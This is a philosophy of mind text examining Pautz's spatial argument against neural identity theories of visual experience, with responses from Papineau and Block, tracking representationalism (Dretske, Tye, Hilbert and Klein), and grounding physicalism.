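Pautz (2023), in *An Argument against Papineau's Qualitative View of Sensory Experience*, considers the experience of seeing an orange move slowly to the right. He defends what he calls the spatial claim, that a correct definition of what it is to have this experience will include spatial terms such as "round" and "moving to the right". He compares the experience with the Japanese flag. To be the Japanese flag is to be a white rectangular banner with a round red area at its center, and any correct definition must mention a shape.

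This goes further than premise 1. The angles of a triangle on a flat surface necessarily add up to 180 degrees, but we can define a triangle without mentioning that. If the spatial claim is true, though, there is a direct argument against Papineau. We can define a neural property by listing types of neurons and the times, directions and intensities at which they fire. That definition won't include "round" or "moving to the right", in the sense in which they apply to the orange, so the experience is not just a neural property.

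Papineau could include round\* and moving-to-the-right\* instead. Pautz replies that these are nothing like the shape and motion the orange seems to have, because nothing like a round thing moving to the right exists in the brain. He concludes that on Papineau's view we are radically wrong about what our experiences are like. He also thinks Papineau can't explain the mistake by saying that we confuse what causes an experience with what the experience is. If things of various shapes regularly gave us headaches, we wouldn't be tempted to think those shapes were part of what it is to have a headache. Papineau can say that headaches lack the structure of visual experience, with its quasi-objects that move independently of us, but he then has to explain why that structure makes us think of roundness in particular.

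In his published reply, Papineau admits that his view conflicts with common sense but argues that common sense is less clear about space than it seems. If you see an orange to the left of a box, you may think that one part of your experience is to the left of another. But if the box is farther away than the orange, few people would say that part of their experience is farther away from them. The moon looks bigger near the horizon than overhead, so you might suppose that it takes up more of your experience there. Yet a coin held at arm's length that just covers the moon in one position also just covers it in the other, and looks the same size both times.

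These examples work against someone who thinks that parts of an experience literally have shapes and positions. Papineau recognizes that Pautz doesn't think this, since the spatial claim requires only that the experience represent something as round. But Pautz himself holds that roundness is neither a property of the experience nor present in it, so Papineau asks why Pautz's complaint doesn't also apply to Pautz. Why isn't he, too, saying that we are radically wrong about our experiences?

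I think Papineau's view is further from common sense than Pautz's. Most people who have R would say that it seems to them that something round is there. Pautz agrees, and rejects only the further idea that part of the experience is itself round. Papineau has to say that R could occur without it seeming to anyone that anything was round, unless "seeming round" just means having round\*.

Papineau's better reply is that the spatial claim has unacceptable consequences. Pautz argues that a brain formed by chance would be related to roundness in a way no physical relation could account for, and he accepts that this relation can't be reduced to anything physical. Papineau calls this position coherent but "explanatorily empty", and describes the relation as a kind of magic. He had already told Pautz in 2014 that he would rather drop the spatial claim than accept such a relation. He thinks a theory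 should explain the evidence and make metaphysical sense, and that it doesn't matter much if it conflicts with traditional ideas.

Pautz denies that the spatial claim is just a traditional idea. He thinks we know it by reflecting on what it is like to see an orange. In his view, we know it as well as we know that two experiences of red are by nature more similar to each other than either is to the smell of chocolate. We have strong reason to believe that claim about red, and no one would give it up to save a theory. Pautz thinks we have much weaker grounds for the kind of physicalism on which every property is physical or functional.

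The comparison with the two reds is a little generous to Pautz. An identity theorist can accept that experiences of red are alike and explain why, because the neural states are alike. The spatial claim would force her to give up a theory that has other support, so she can reasonably demand more evidence for it. But the causal argument for physicalism doesn't support Papineau's position in particular. It is a reason to think that R is physical, whereas Papineau needs a reason to think that a person could have R without having any experience as of a round thing. Block identifies R with a neural state but doesn't think a person could have R without such an experience, so he has to find a neural state that is necessarily about round things.

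## Could a brain state be necessarily about external shapes?

If an identity theorist accepts that anyone who has R has an experience as of a round thing, she has to reject premise 2 of Pautz's argument, which says that something could have N without having such an experience. Papineau can accept premise 2 because he thinks that experiences have truth conditions only because of contingent facts about a subject's environment. He can say that something could also have R without having an experience as of a round thing. Premise 2 is a problem for theorists like Block, who think that some visual experiences are by their nature about shapes.

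Pautz supports premise 2 with three imagined cases. Nobody knows which neural property N is, so the cases leave it unspecified. A critic can insert any property a theorist proposes into each case and ask whether anything there would make it an experience as of a round thing.

### Slug, Blurg and a brain that forms by chance

Slug is a creature with beliefs who sometimes has N, but round things don't cause N in him, and N doesn't lead him to reach for anything or form any belief. Pautz thinks that Slug could have N without seeming to see anything round. N also wouldn't enable him to think about roundness, give him a reason to believe that something round was present, or match some surroundings but not others. If Pautz is right, N in Slug would lack all four properties he attributes to R: externality, grounding, justification and matching.

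Slug has to be a believer because grounding and justification concern only believers. According to grounding, R gives the ability to think about roundness to anyone who can have beliefs at all. With B for being able to have beliefs and G for being able to think about roundness, the claim is:

□∀x((Rx ∧ Bx) → Gx)

To show that this isn't true of N, we need a possible creature that has N and has beliefs but can't think about roundness:

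◇∃x(Nx ∧ Bx ∧ ¬Gx)

An ordinary garden slug would be no help because it presumably has no beliefs, so it couldn't think about roundness even if it had R. It also couldn't have a reason to believe that something is round, since only a creature that can believe something can have a reason to believe it. We also have to suppose that Slug hasn't learned about round things by touch. If he had, he could think about roundness whatever effect N had.

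Blurg also has beliefs, but in him N has a function. Bodily damage causes N, and N makes him avoid whatever hurt him, much as pain does in us. If N is about anything in Blurg, it seems to be about damage. It would then be accurate when part of his body was injured, whatever the shapes of the things around him, and it would give him thoughts about injuries and reasons to believe he was injured. Pautz again concludes that N lacks all four properties.

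Blurg is needed as well as Slug because some identity theorists have an answer to Slug that doesn't work for Blurg. In a note, Pautz reports Block's suggestion that someone could have an experience with no cognitive access to it, as may be true of a patient known as GK. Many people find this hard to believe, but Pautz sees a possible argument for it. We count the vapor in the air as water, even though we can't detect it by ordinary methods, because H2O is the simplest property that fits our use of the word "water". In the same way, the simplest physical property that fits our use of "experience" may leave out whatever gives us access to our experiences. If so, a believer could have R and be unable to think anything on the basis of it. Grounding would then be true only of people with access to their experiences, so Slug, who has no access to N, wouldn't be a counterexample to it. Blurg still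 would be, because N affects what he does and presumably what he believes.

In the third case, the tissue needed for N forms by chance, without the rest of a brain. In Pautz's later version, it pops into existence and has N for five minutes without any external cause. It has no eyes, no ears and no way of moving anything. It also has no evolutionary history and belongs to no species, so he says it doesn't really count as a human brain. The world contains no other minds, so nobody can give N a meaning the way people give meanings to marks on paper.

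The tissue case is meant to show that N lacks externality and matching. It can't show that N lacks grounding or justification, because the tissue probably has no beliefs. Pautz agrees with Block that a brain with your experiences but no body would be deceived about its surroundings. But he thinks that if we know only that some cells are firing in pattern N, we haven't found anything for them to be deceived about.

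Blurg's case is less clear than it looks. If you close your eyes and press gently on the outer corner of one of them, you will probably see a roundish patch of light, so pressure on your body can cause an experience as of something round. An identity theorist can say that injuries affect Blurg in a similar way. When he cuts his foot, he seems to see a red, round thing, and he pulls the foot back. Her critic will point out that your visual system normally responds to light from round objects and Blurg's N never does. But this counts against her only if the normal causes of an experience determine which shape it is of, which she denies.

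### What N would detect if it were wired normally

A theorist who wants to connect N with roundness can appeal to what N *would* do. Even the chance-formed tissue has a property that a lump of fat lacks. If you joined it to eyes and a body as N is joined to them in a normal human, round things would cause N. According to Pautz, Papineau raised this possibility in 2014, when he was more ambivalent about denying premise 1 than he is now.

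Pautz answers that N would detect something else if it were wired differently. The same tissue could be connected to different receptors so that triangles or any color caused N, or to a computer so that N responded to patterns of bits. N's effects could also vary. In us it leads to reaching and grasping, but in another creature it might lead to different movements, or to digits on a screen. The tissue has no evolutionary history and no species, so nothing about it makes one of these arrangements the correct one.

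A fuel gauge has the same problem once you take it out of the car. A needle halfway up would show half a tank if you connected the gauge to a fuel sensor, and a middling temperature if you connected it to a thermometer. If nobody had designed the gauge or printed "F" and "E" on it, we couldn't say whether it was for measuring fuel or temperature.

The theorist could simply make human beings the standard. On this proposal, the tissue's state is about roundness because N detects roundness in actual humans. Pautz raises three objections:

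- The choice of humans is arbitrary. If we chose a possible population of brains connected to computers instead, the same tissue would represent nothing but patterns of bits.
- Suppose the chance-formed brain could think. It would be able to think about roundness because of what happens in a species that doesn't exist in its world. That is a bizarre explanation of what anyone can think.
- If it turned out that we were all brains in vats, there would be no normal humans in whom N detects round things. It would then be false that we sometimes have experiences as of round things, which is surely the wrong result.

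The theorist might dispute the charge of arbitrariness, since we introduced the phrase "an experience as of a round thing" to describe our own experiences. But that explains only why we use the phrase as we do, not how N could give the brain itself a thought about roundness.

The appeal to normal wiring also fails for Slug and Blurg. N has no role in Slug's species, so there is no normal wiring to appeal to. Blurg does have normal wiring, but it connects N with damage, so the theorist would have to say that Blurg's nervous system is wired incorrectly even though it works exactly as it evolved to.

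### A magical theory of representation?

An identity theorist can also say that N is about roundness by its own nature, without needing any wiring. Pautz calls this a magical theory of representation. The phrase echoes Putnam, who in 1981 imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happened to look like a drawing of Winston Churchill. Putnam denied that the trail depicted Churchill. The ant had never seen him and had no intention of drawing anyone, and a line can't refer to a man just because of its shape.

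A full description of N would mention kinds of neurons and when, where and how strongly they fire. Pautz says that if we consider that pattern alone, it looks arbitrary that it should come with an experience of roundness rather than another shape.

The connection would be less arbitrary if a general rule linked neural patterns to shapes. In *A Simple View of Consciousness*, Pautz compares this idea with measurement. The mass of a 1,000-gram bag of flour is an intrinsic property of the bag, but it stands in a definite relation to the number 1,000 because masses and numbers have matching structures. Pautz doubts that neural patterns match the things we experience in a similar way, and says he knows of nobody who has defended such a view. The known matches between neural activity and how reddish or bluish a color looks are imperfect. Tastes and sounds are hard to put numbers on. We also experience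 qualities as being in various places, so the rule would have to link a firing pattern to a whole spatial arrangement.

The brain contains maps of the visual field, in which neighboring cells respond to neighboring places, but Pautz considers them much too rough for this purpose. The map in V1, for example, is heavily distorted. If you look at the center of a ring, the ring activates a nearly straight band in each half of the brain. Later processing could correct such distortions, but someone or something would still need to read the corrected map as a map of shapes.

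Measurement has a version of this problem. The same amount of flour is 1,000 in grams and about 2.2 in pounds, and nothing about the flour makes grams the right unit, so we choose one. If N matches roundness under one rule and triangularity under another, the theorist must ask what makes one rule correct, just as she had to ask what made one wiring correct.

So the connection between N and roundness may have no further explanation. Does that show that it doesn't exist? A theorist who already identifies N with R, and who accepts premise 1, can argue as follows:

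1. R = N
2. □∀x(Rx → Dx)
3. So □∀x(Nx → Dx)

This argument is valid, and its conclusion is the negation of Pautz's premise 2. Pautz starts from the possibility of N without D and concludes that R isn't N, while she starts from the claim that R is N and concludes that N without D is impossible. If the only reason to accept Pautz's premise is that a neural state obviously isn't an experience as of a round thing, then he is assuming what she denies. On her view, Slug has an experience as of a round thing even though it is of no use to him.

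Pautz himself gives a reason to be wary here. Tye has suggested that we could know without any scientific evidence that a brain formed by chance would have no experiences. Pautz disagrees. He thinks that we generally can't know facts about experience from physical facts without such evidence, so we can't describe a case in purely physical terms and then insist that intuition tells us whether it involves experience. He says the same about the system of Chinese citizens. But D is the property of having an experience as of a round thing, so anyone who says that Slug lacks D is making a judgment about experience from a physical description. Pautz could reply that he leaves open whether Slug has some experience and says only that nothing makes it an experience of roundness. The identity theorist will say that being N makes it one.

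I think grounding gives Pautz his best chance of avoiding the charge that he begs the question. We can judge whether Blurg can think about roundness by asking whether he ever sorts things by shape, or learns that one shape rolls and another doesn't, without guessing what anything is like for him. If he does none of this, and N only ever leads him to look after his injuries, that is good evidence that N hasn't given him thoughts about roundness, and it doesn't depend on first deciding whether N is R. An identity theorist who accepts grounding has to say that Blurg can still have such thoughts. When he hurts himself, he can think "something is that way", and the thought is true only if something is round, though nothing he does would ever reveal this. She might prefer to weaken grounding, perhaps by limiting it to creatures whose experiences are connected with their beliefs in roughly the way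 ours are. Blurg would then no longer be a counterexample, and she could still accept externality and matching.

Even if the charge of magic doesn't refute her, it may still count against her theory. Identity theorists already admit a gap in their explanation. Block writes that we have no idea why the neural basis of an experience is the basis of that experience rather than of another one, or of none. He argues that a biological theory still deals with this gap better than its rivals in neuroscience. An identity theorist might say that the connection between N and roundness is part of the same gap, and that anyone who accepts the gap can accept the connection.

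But the usual response to the gap is to say that R and N are the same property, which leaves no link between them to explain. N and roundness are different properties, since N belongs to people, not to round things like plates and tomatoes. So if N can't occur without an experience of that particular shape, we can still ask why. We can't answer that in the way chemists use the structure of the molecules to explain why H2O dissolves salt.

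The theorist can explain part of it. You have D when you see a tomato, but also when you see a green plate or the full moon, and these experiences have different neural bases. Since D is a phenomenal property too, she should identify it with a more general neural property that all these bases share. Anyone with N must then have D, just as anything scarlet must be red, and nobody finds that mysterious. But this doesn't explain why the general property is an experience of *roundness*. Finding out what the neural states have in common wouldn't explain it either, because they could all have occurred in a brain like Blurg's.

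### How much N would have to include

Another reply is that the three cases leave out part of N. When we picture a neural state doing nothing of interest in Slug, we may be picturing only V, the local activity in the visual cortex. But N is a global neural property, and if it includes the ways V affects the rest of the brain, it must have those effects in anyone who has it. It also couldn't play the role of pain in Blurg, because a brain organized around injury would lack the surroundings that N requires.

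Whether this works depends on the surroundings. Suppose N adds to V only the feedback loop and the brain-stem connections that Block tentatively counts as necessary. Neither has much to do with round things. Slug or Blurg might have both, and the chance-formed tissue has them by definition, since Pautz describes that case as containing whatever N requires. A larger N would only require more tissue to form by chance.

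So a bigger N helps only if the additions favor roundness, and perhaps they could. When you see a plate face on, you expect it to look the same if someone spins it on the spot, and you don't expect that of a triangle. If N included this expectation, wiring N to triangles would produce a creature whose expectations kept failing. We could also include a readiness to curl the fingers around the edge, and the ability to recognize a ball by touch as having the same shape. The more we included, the fewer ways there would be to wire N to the world so that everything fitted. This answers Pautz better than pointing to normal wiring alone, because it gives a reason to call some wirings wrong.

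It still wouldn't single out roundness completely. A computer simulation could send signals that met all these expectations, including the ones about spinning, though nothing in the computer was round. The theorist might accept this and say the tissue's experience is still of roundness, but then she is no longer relying on the size of N to explain why.

A large N also has the drawback that people can have R without much of what we have just added. Someone who is completely locked in can't reach for a tomato but can still see one. A newborn baby might see a tomato as you do before she has any idea how things look when they spin. If N includes motor plans or learned expectations, these people have R without N, so R is not N.

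The identity theorist therefore faces a dilemma. If she keeps N small, it seems that N could occur without being directed at anything round, but if she makes N large enough to connect it with roundness, it seems that R could occur without N.

The part of this dilemma about a large N seems to repeat the multiple realizability argument. The claim that R can occur without N is that argument's second premise. If the premise is true, we could use it to refute the identity theory without mentioning shapes. If the theorist has a good reply to it, she can use the same reply here.

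But a critic of the identity theory who wants to show that a large N isn't R can use less controversial examples than Putnam did. She needs only a human being who sees a tomato as you do but lacks some ability that the theorist has built into N, so she doesn't have to know how an octopus feels or whether silicon could be conscious. We even have reports from locked-in patients who recovered. However, each such example rules out only one version of N. The theorist can respond by leaving out whatever the patient lacks, and nothing in the identity theory counts against this, because the theorist was always looking for the neural property that is present exactly when R is.

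As she leaves things out and N gets smaller, Pautz's argument has to rely on the other part of the dilemma. This part is new, and only it is independent of multiple realizability. It concerns having N without R, whereas the octopus and the silicon duplicate were supposed to have R without N, so a theorist who rejects silicon pain has not yet addressed it. But it depends on our judgment that N could occur without any experience as of a round thing. This is the argument's most disputable premise, and she can call it question-begging.

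The two arguments make each other harder to answer. The theorist has to leave things out of N to allow for creatures unlike us, but she has to add things to tie N to roundness. Lewis and Kim adjusted the identity theory to fit octopuses and Martians by letting a different physical state be pain in each kind of creature. A theorist who did the same for R would have several unrelated states, each necessarily about the same shape, and would need to explain how they all came to be about it.

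Block can avoid the dilemma by keeping N small and insisting that the chance-formed tissue is tricked. He would then have to accept that a piece of brain that has never had contact with anything is mistaken about whether something round is in front of it. Nobody has shown that this is impossible. But he would also have to explain how the tissue is related to roundness, since it isn't round and has never been affected by a round thing.

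## Environmental tracking or an irreducible relation grounded in the brain

According to Fred Dretske and Michael Tye's theory, tracking representationalism, you have an experience as of a round thing because your visual system responds to round things. A brain with no such connection to the world has no such experience, whatever its neurons are doing. Round things have been reflecting light into the eyes of humans and their ancestors for hundreds of millions of years, but nothing round has ever affected the piece of brain that forms by chance, so the theory implies that you can experience roundness and it can't. Pautz thinks this theory gives the brain too small a part. He suggests that N alone relates you to roundness, and that we can't analyze this relation in physical terms.

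### What tracking is

A subject phenomenally represents a property when her experience matches the world only if something has that property. Pautz states the tracking account of this relation roughly as follows:

To phenomenally represent *y* is to be in an inner state that realizes an experience and that the presence of *y* would cause under biologically normal conditions.

In humans the inner state is neural, but the definition doesn't require this. The definition also requires the state to realize an experience, because many inner states track things we never feel, as when nerve endings in your arteries respond to your blood pressure. Dretske and Tye hold that such a state must be available to thought. Others prefer a general condition on the state of the brain.

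Tye counts conditions as biologically normal when the senses work as they evolved to, in the sort of environment they evolved for. Dretske says instead that a state represents roundness if its evolutionary history gives it the biological function of indicating roundness. According to Pautz, Tye adopted a similar historical account in 2012.

The definition also covers hallucination. When you hallucinate a tomato, nothing round is causing your neural state, but round things would cause that state in normal conditions, so you still represent roundness. Similarly, a short-circuited doorbell may ring when nobody is there, but the ringing still means that someone is at the door.

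R involves color as well as shape, so on this theory, having R is being in a state that tracks both roundness and a certain way of reflecting light, at a certain place in front of you. To find out what the smell of peppermint is, an identity theorist would study a pattern of neural firing, while Dretske and Tye would study the chemical that the pattern tracks. "Peer as long as you like at the detailed functioning of the brain," Tye wrote in 1995, and you won't find the character of experience there. Speaks (2015), in *Is Phenomenal Character Out There in the World?*, describes how Tye later came to identify phenomenal character with the properties that experiences represent, rather than with the representing of them. R is a property of people, not of tomatoes, so Tye's earlier view is the one to compare with the identity theory.

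### The spatial argument

Pautz rejects tracking representationalism, but he has also constructed what he considers the best argument for it:

1. Necessarily, anyone who has R phenomenally represents roundness.
2. Phenomenally representing roundness depends on tracking roundness, and not only on one's internal state.
3. So having R depends on more than one's internal state.

The first premise is the claim of external directedness that Block accepts and Papineau denies. The second is an inference to the best explanation. The tracking theorist can explain why a neural pattern goes with roundness rather than another shape by saying that round things cause it. She also needs no special relation between minds and shapes, since her account uses only causes and biological functions, which we already need to explain hearts and thermometers.

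Tracking theorists can extend the argument to color. As Berkeley noticed, the redness you see seems to fill the same region as the roundness, so it would be odd if the roundness were a property of the tomato and the redness a property of your brain. Tracking theorists conclude that the redness is also a property of the tomato's surface. They have more trouble explaining blurry vision, itches and the unpleasantness of pain. For instance, a blurry experience of a tomato differs from a clear one, even though it needn't represent the tomato itself as fuzzy.

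### Duplicates without experiences

The theory conflicts directly with the identity of R and N. If T is the tracking property that Dretske and Tye identify with R, then:

1. R = T
2. ◇∃x(Nx ∧ ¬Tx)
3. So R ≠ N

The chance-formed brain is an example that supports premise 2. It has N, but it has no eyes and no evolutionary history, so no conditions are biologically normal for it and none of its states has the function of tracking anything. An identity theorist could accuse Pautz of assuming what she denies when he argued that something could have N without an experience as of a round thing. She can't make that accusation here, because we can determine whether the brain has T from its causes and history, without assuming anything about what it feels, so she has to reject premise 1.

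The theory also allows R without N. A creature with a quite different internal makeup could have R by having a state that tracks the same shape and surface property and is available to its thoughts. Biological supervenience also fails, as it does on any theory that makes the environment part of the basis.

The implications are harder to accept when the duplicate is a whole person. Suppose an exact copy of a man called Harold forms by chance in a swamp. Swamp Harold can walk and talk, and he will complain of a headache if Harold has one. But he has no evolutionary history, so according to Dretske's and Tye's versions of the theory, he experiences nothing.

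Both philosophers admit that this is hard to believe. Dretske called the opposing internalist intuition powerful, and Tye wrote that rejecting it is "deeply counterintuitive." They reply that similar intuitions about other things are wrong. For example, a copy of a gas gauge that formed by chance is not a gas gauge, because it isn't for measuring anything, though we might have assumed that any exact copy would be one. However, although most of us happily stop calling the copy a gauge once someone points this out, we still think that Swamp Harold's head hurts.

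Pautz is an internalist, but he doesn't think the intuition about Swamp Harold supports internalism. He thinks we can't settle the case from a physical description alone, just as we can't with the chance-formed brain or the Chinese citizens. So although the two sides describe Swamp Harold differently, the case isn't evidence for either.

### Inverted Earth

Block's best-known argument against the tracking theory has a similar weakness. On Inverted Earth, everything has the opposite color from its counterpart here, so the sky is yellow. In the version Block made famous, scientists put color-inverting lenses in your eyes and take you there while you are asleep. When you wake up, the sky looks blue as usual because the lenses cancel the inversion. Block argued that after many years your brain states would come to represent the colors of your new surroundings, but the sky would still look blue.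 He concluded that what your experiences are like can't consist in what they represent.

If the function of a brain state depends on evolution, moving to another planet doesn't change it. A tracking theorist can then say that your state still represents blue and that you are wrong about the sky. Pautz describes a version that blocks this reply. A species physically just like ours evolved on Inverted Earth, where the light has always made yellow things send "blue" light to the eye. Harold looking at our blue sky and his twin on Inverted Earth looking at the yellow sky there are both in neural state S. S has the function of tracking blue in Harold and yellow in his twin, so the tracking theory implies that the two skies look different to them.

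It is disputed whether this result is wrong. The twins' brains are exactly alike, but that doesn't show that their experiences are alike unless experience depends on the brain alone. Block said that we could assume it does. Pautz, citing Joseph Levine, objects that tracking theorists deny exactly this claim. The traveler in Block's version provides further evidence, since he would remember how the sky used to look and report no change. But his failure to notice a change is weak evidence, because a tracking theorist who thought that the content of his experiences had gradually shifted could say that the content of his memories had shifted too.

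### Hilbert and Klein's defense

Pautz thinks tracking theorists should worry less about such cases and more about experiments. We have already described his evidence that experiences match neural responses better than they match external properties, and his example of Mabel and Maxwell. *The real trouble with phenomenal externalism* (2014) adds similar examples for other senses. It appeared in *Consciousness Inside and Out* (Brown 2014) with a reply by David Hilbert and Colin Klein and an answer from Pautz. The reply, *No problem*, defends the tracking theory without claiming that it is true.

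They begin with the match between experiences and neural responses, which they think a tracking theorist should expect. An animal can't track acidity without sensors for it and circuits that process the sensors' signals, and evolution will tend to organize these circuits systematically. Pautz (2014), in *Ignoring the real problems for phenomenal externalism*, agrees that the match is consistent with the theory but denies that the theory predicts it. If all that matters is what a neural state tracks, a state that represents twice as much heat could have three times the firing rate, or even a lower one. Similarly, the numeral "1,000" represents a larger number than "10" without being written in larger type.

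Hilbert and Klein also point out that a curved relationship can be as informative as a straight one. Pain grows much faster than the heat that causes it, but someone who knew the curve could still work out the temperature from the pain. Pautz accepts this. He never denied that pains track temperatures, and his examples depend on it.

One of these examples involves Mild and Severe, who belong to different species. Heat causes neural activity in both, but Severe's neural activity and pain ratings increase faster as the temperature rises. Pautz supposes that their states nevertheless track exactly the same temperatures. He argues that Severe's pain is more intense, although the tracking theory implies that the two pains are the same.

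Hilbert and Klein agree that the pains differ but think a tracking theorist can explain why. Two creatures can track the same quantity and get different information about it. Suppose one creature has only two states, one for heat above 46°C and one for anything cooler, while a second creature has many states for different temperatures. Or suppose Coarse can distinguish temperatures only to within 1°C, while Fine can distinguish them to within 0.1°C. We would expect these creatures to feel heat differently, and tracking theory implies that they do, because their experiences represent different things. Hilbert and Klein say the same is true of Mild and Severe.

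Pautz replies that Severe's states don't make finer distinctions between temperatures than Mild's. Mild and Severe have the same number of states, and each of Mild's states corresponds to one of Severe's that covers the same range, such as 45.0 to 45.3°C. Only the firing rates differ. Similarly, two devices could each play a note for every range of temperature and change notes at the same points, while one climbs the scale faster as the temperature rises. Both would give the same information about the temperature. Pautz adds that even if Severe's states did make finer distinctions, this wouldn't explain why Severe is in more pain. That seems right, since telling more temperatures apart isn't the same as being hurt more by each of them.

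Hilbert and Klein have a better reply in the case of taste. Yuck and Yum eat the same berries, which are poisonous to Yuck and an important food for Yum. The berries taste like poison dart frogs to Yuck and like bananas to Yum. Pautz again supposes that the two track the same chemical property and argues that their experiences differ. Hilbert and Klein answer that an experience carries information only as one of the set of states the creature could have been in. If berries taste like frogs to Yuck, he must be representing something berries and frogs have in common, perhaps some aspect of their chemistry or their effect on his digestion.

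Pautz objects that Yuck tastes the berries before digesting them. He adds that he has assumed from the start that Yuck's and Yum's states track the same properties. He is entitled to assume this if a state simply represents what would cause it in normal conditions. But a tracking theorist could revise the theory so that similarities among a creature's inner states help determine what each state represents. Yuck and Yum could then detect the same chemical and still represent different things. On this hybrid theory, their experiences would still be about the berries, but Tye would have to give up the claim that we can't find the character of experience by studying the brain.

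### Is anything round in the way we experience?

The spatial argument assumes that tomatoes have the roundness we experience, because otherwise nobody could track it. But Chalmers thinks that nothing in our world has the property that R presents, which he calls "perfect roundness". On his view, tomatoes have imperfect roundness, a complicated physical property that normally causes R but is nothing like the roundness we experience. He holds this view because the simple spatial relations we seem to see are hard to find in relativity, in string theory, and in some interpretations of quantum mechanics. He still thinks that people can speak truly when they call a tomato round, because he takes the ordinary word to refer to imperfect roundness.

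If he is right, a tracking theorist can't explain how we represent perfect roundness. Nothing has ever caused a human brain state by being perfectly round, and under our laws of nature nothing could. Yet Chalmers thinks we do represent it, so he needs another explanation.

Pautz doesn't endorse Chalmers's view about shape. He mentions it to show that someone could reasonably reject a premise of the spatial argument. But the physics allows a more modest conclusion. According to relativity, a ball that is round as measured by someone traveling with it is flattened as measured by someone it rushes past. We could infer that nothing is round, or that roundness is always relative to a frame of reference, which is closer to what the stretched planet suggested about R. A tracking theorist can accept that we track roundness relative to our own frame.

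### External content without external character

Some of what an experience represents may depend on a person's surroundings even if the way it feels doesn't. Suppose you and a stranger in another city are looking at tomatoes that are exactly alike, and your brains are in the same state. Each experience is about a different tomato. If the particular tomato is part of what an experience represents, the two experiences have different contents, but you could both have R.

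Speaks (2006), in *Intentionalism and internalism about phenomenal character*, defends what he calls minimal intentionalism, the principle that if two experiences of the same sense have the same content, they have the same phenomenal character. This doesn't imply that a difference in content always brings a difference in character, so an internalist can accept both the principle and the claim about the tomatoes.

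Her view faces a problem if surroundings can also determine which colors people represent. Suppose Harold looks at a large yellow wall while his twin on Inverted Earth looks at the yellow sky.

1. Both of them represent yellow, so by minimal intentionalism they have the same color experience.
2. Harold's twin is in the same brain state as Harold is in when he looks at our blue sky, so by internalism *those* experiences are the same.
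3. So the yellow wall and the blue sky look the same color to Harold.

This is plainly false, so one of the assumptions must be wrong. *Conflicts between internalism about phenomenal character, externalism about content, and intentionalism* (Speaks 2009) discusses conflicts of this kind, which Speaks calls content inversion, and considers limiting externalism about content. For example, an internalist could say that your surroundings determine which object you are seeing, and whether you represent it as a tomato or as another fruit that looks the same, but not which colors and shapes you experience. Pautz attributes much the same position to Chalmers and Terence Horgan.

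So an identity theorist can accept that the environment contributes to what we perceive and think about. But this doesn't help her with roundness, because being as of a round thing is part of what R is like, and she wants the brain to determine what R is like.

The tracking theory can still give biology a role in experience. Saad points out that we can define tracking by evolution, so that a state tracks roundness if it varies with roundness in the conditions for which natural selection favored it. This hybrid version of the theory is compatible with the biological requirement but not with the two stronger theses. On this version, a newly built robot would have no experiences because, like the chance-formed brain, it would have no states that evolved to track anything.

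Whether this excludes every machine depends on what counts as selection. Adrian Thompson's chips, for example, are products of artificial evolution. To exclude such machines, a tracking theorist has to insist on natural selection among living things. The spatial argument does not require that restriction, since a state that evolved in a laboratory could track roundness just as reliably.

### The brain-in-a-vat argument

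Pautz argues that an internalist who rejects the tracking theory can't explain the relation between an experience and the shape it represents in physical terms. His example is again the chance-formed piece of brain, though he calls it a brain in a vat.

1. If internalism is true, N is enough for R, so the brain has R.
2. Necessarily, anyone who has R has an experience that matches the world only if something is round.
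3. So the brain phenomenally represents roundness.
4. The brain has no physical or functional relation to roundness that could be the relation of phenomenally representing it.
5. So if internalism is true, phenomenal representation is not a physical or functional relation.

A tracking theorist can accept this conditional conclusion and treat it as a reason to reject internalism, while an internalist who follows Papineau can avoid it by denying step 2.

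Some philosophers object to step 3 because it treats roundness as something the brain could be related to. Uriah Kriegel and Angela Mendelovici don't believe in properties that nothing has, so they would say that roundness doesn't exist in a universe with no round things. Pautz answers by adding a tomato to the brain's universe, in a place where the two can't affect each other. Roundness now exists even by their standards, and the brain's experience matches the world only if something is round. Since nothing physical connects the brain with the tomato's shape, the question of what relates them remains.

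Pautz borrows a point from Hartry Field to explain why an identity theorist doesn't answer it just by identifying R with N. Identity theorists usually discuss properties that a person has on her own, such as having a headache. But representing something is a relation, so saying what state a person is in doesn't yet say how she is related to what the state represents. Similarly, even a complete description of an aunt on her own doesn't help explain what it is for one person to be another's aunt.

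Pautz supports step 4 by considering the candidate relations in turn. The relation can't be tracking because the brain tracks nothing, and what N *would* track, as we have already seen, depends on the wiring. He then considers the theory that an experience represents roundness if it typically leads to actions appropriate for round things, such as curving the fingers in a certain way. This theory doesn't work for the brain, which has no body and so cannot act. It isn't promising even for people with bodies, since no behavior is appropriate for one exact shade of red but not for the next.

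The remaining option is to define phenomenal representation with a list: someone phenomenally represents a property when she has N and the property is roundness, or has N1 and the property is squareness, or has N2 and the property is moving to the left, and so on for every neural state that is an experience. The brain has N, so it represents roundness by the first item on the list. Field had considered a similar theory of reference, on which a word refers to a thing if the word is "France" and the thing is France, or the word is "Eiffel Tower" and the thing is the Eiffel Tower, and so on. A list like this may get every case right and still not explain what referring is.

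Pautz has two further objections to the list. First, other possible creatures could have neural states unlike any of ours and experience qualities that nobody has ever experienced, so a list of actual states and qualities would leave them out. Second, countless lists agree about humans but disagree about aliens. The same alien state might represent a shape on one list and something nonspatial on another. If nothing makes one list the correct one, there is no fact about whether the alien experiences shapes, which Pautz finds absurd. Papineau, who thinks there may be no fact about whether an alien is conscious, would presumably be less worried.

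In an earlier paper, Pautz reached a similar conclusion without assuming that the brain alone determines experience. He assumed only that having an experience relates us to external properties, and that two individuals, like Mabel and Maxwell, can track the same property but experience different ones. If so, phenomenal representation can't be tracking. Someone who thinks that experience depends partly on the environment therefore also has to say what the relation is. She has more options than an internalist, though, because she can propose a physical relation that includes both what a state tracks and how it resembles the creature's other states.

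### Grounding

Pautz thinks an internalist should accept that the relation is irreducible and add that brain states *ground* it, meaning that it holds in virtue of them. For example, an apple is colored in virtue of being red, but being red and being colored are different properties, since lemons are colored too. Similarly, we can accept that an action is wrong in virtue of being done only to cause harm without thinking that "wrong" means "done only to cause harm." Pautz compares his proposal with G. E. Moore's view that goodness is a simple property we can't analyze, but that things can't differ in goodness without differing in some other way.

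With D again for the property of having an experience as of a round thing, the proposal has three parts:

- R may be identical with N, as the identity theorist says.
- D is not identical with any neural property, because having D is standing in an irreducible relation to roundness.
- N grounds D, so nothing could have N without having D.

This gives the identity theorist an answer to the argument from Leibniz's Law, because the argument's second premise was that something could have N without D. But she also holds that all phenomenal properties are biological, and D is a phenomenal property. She therefore has to give up that general claim, though she can still identify R with N.

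She may have to give up R = N as well. Pautz thinks that having an experience consists in representing certain properties. On that view, R is the property of representing roundness and redness, so N grounds R but is also distinct from it. Saad calls the general position biological grounding physicalism. It gives up the identity theory but keeps biological supervenience.

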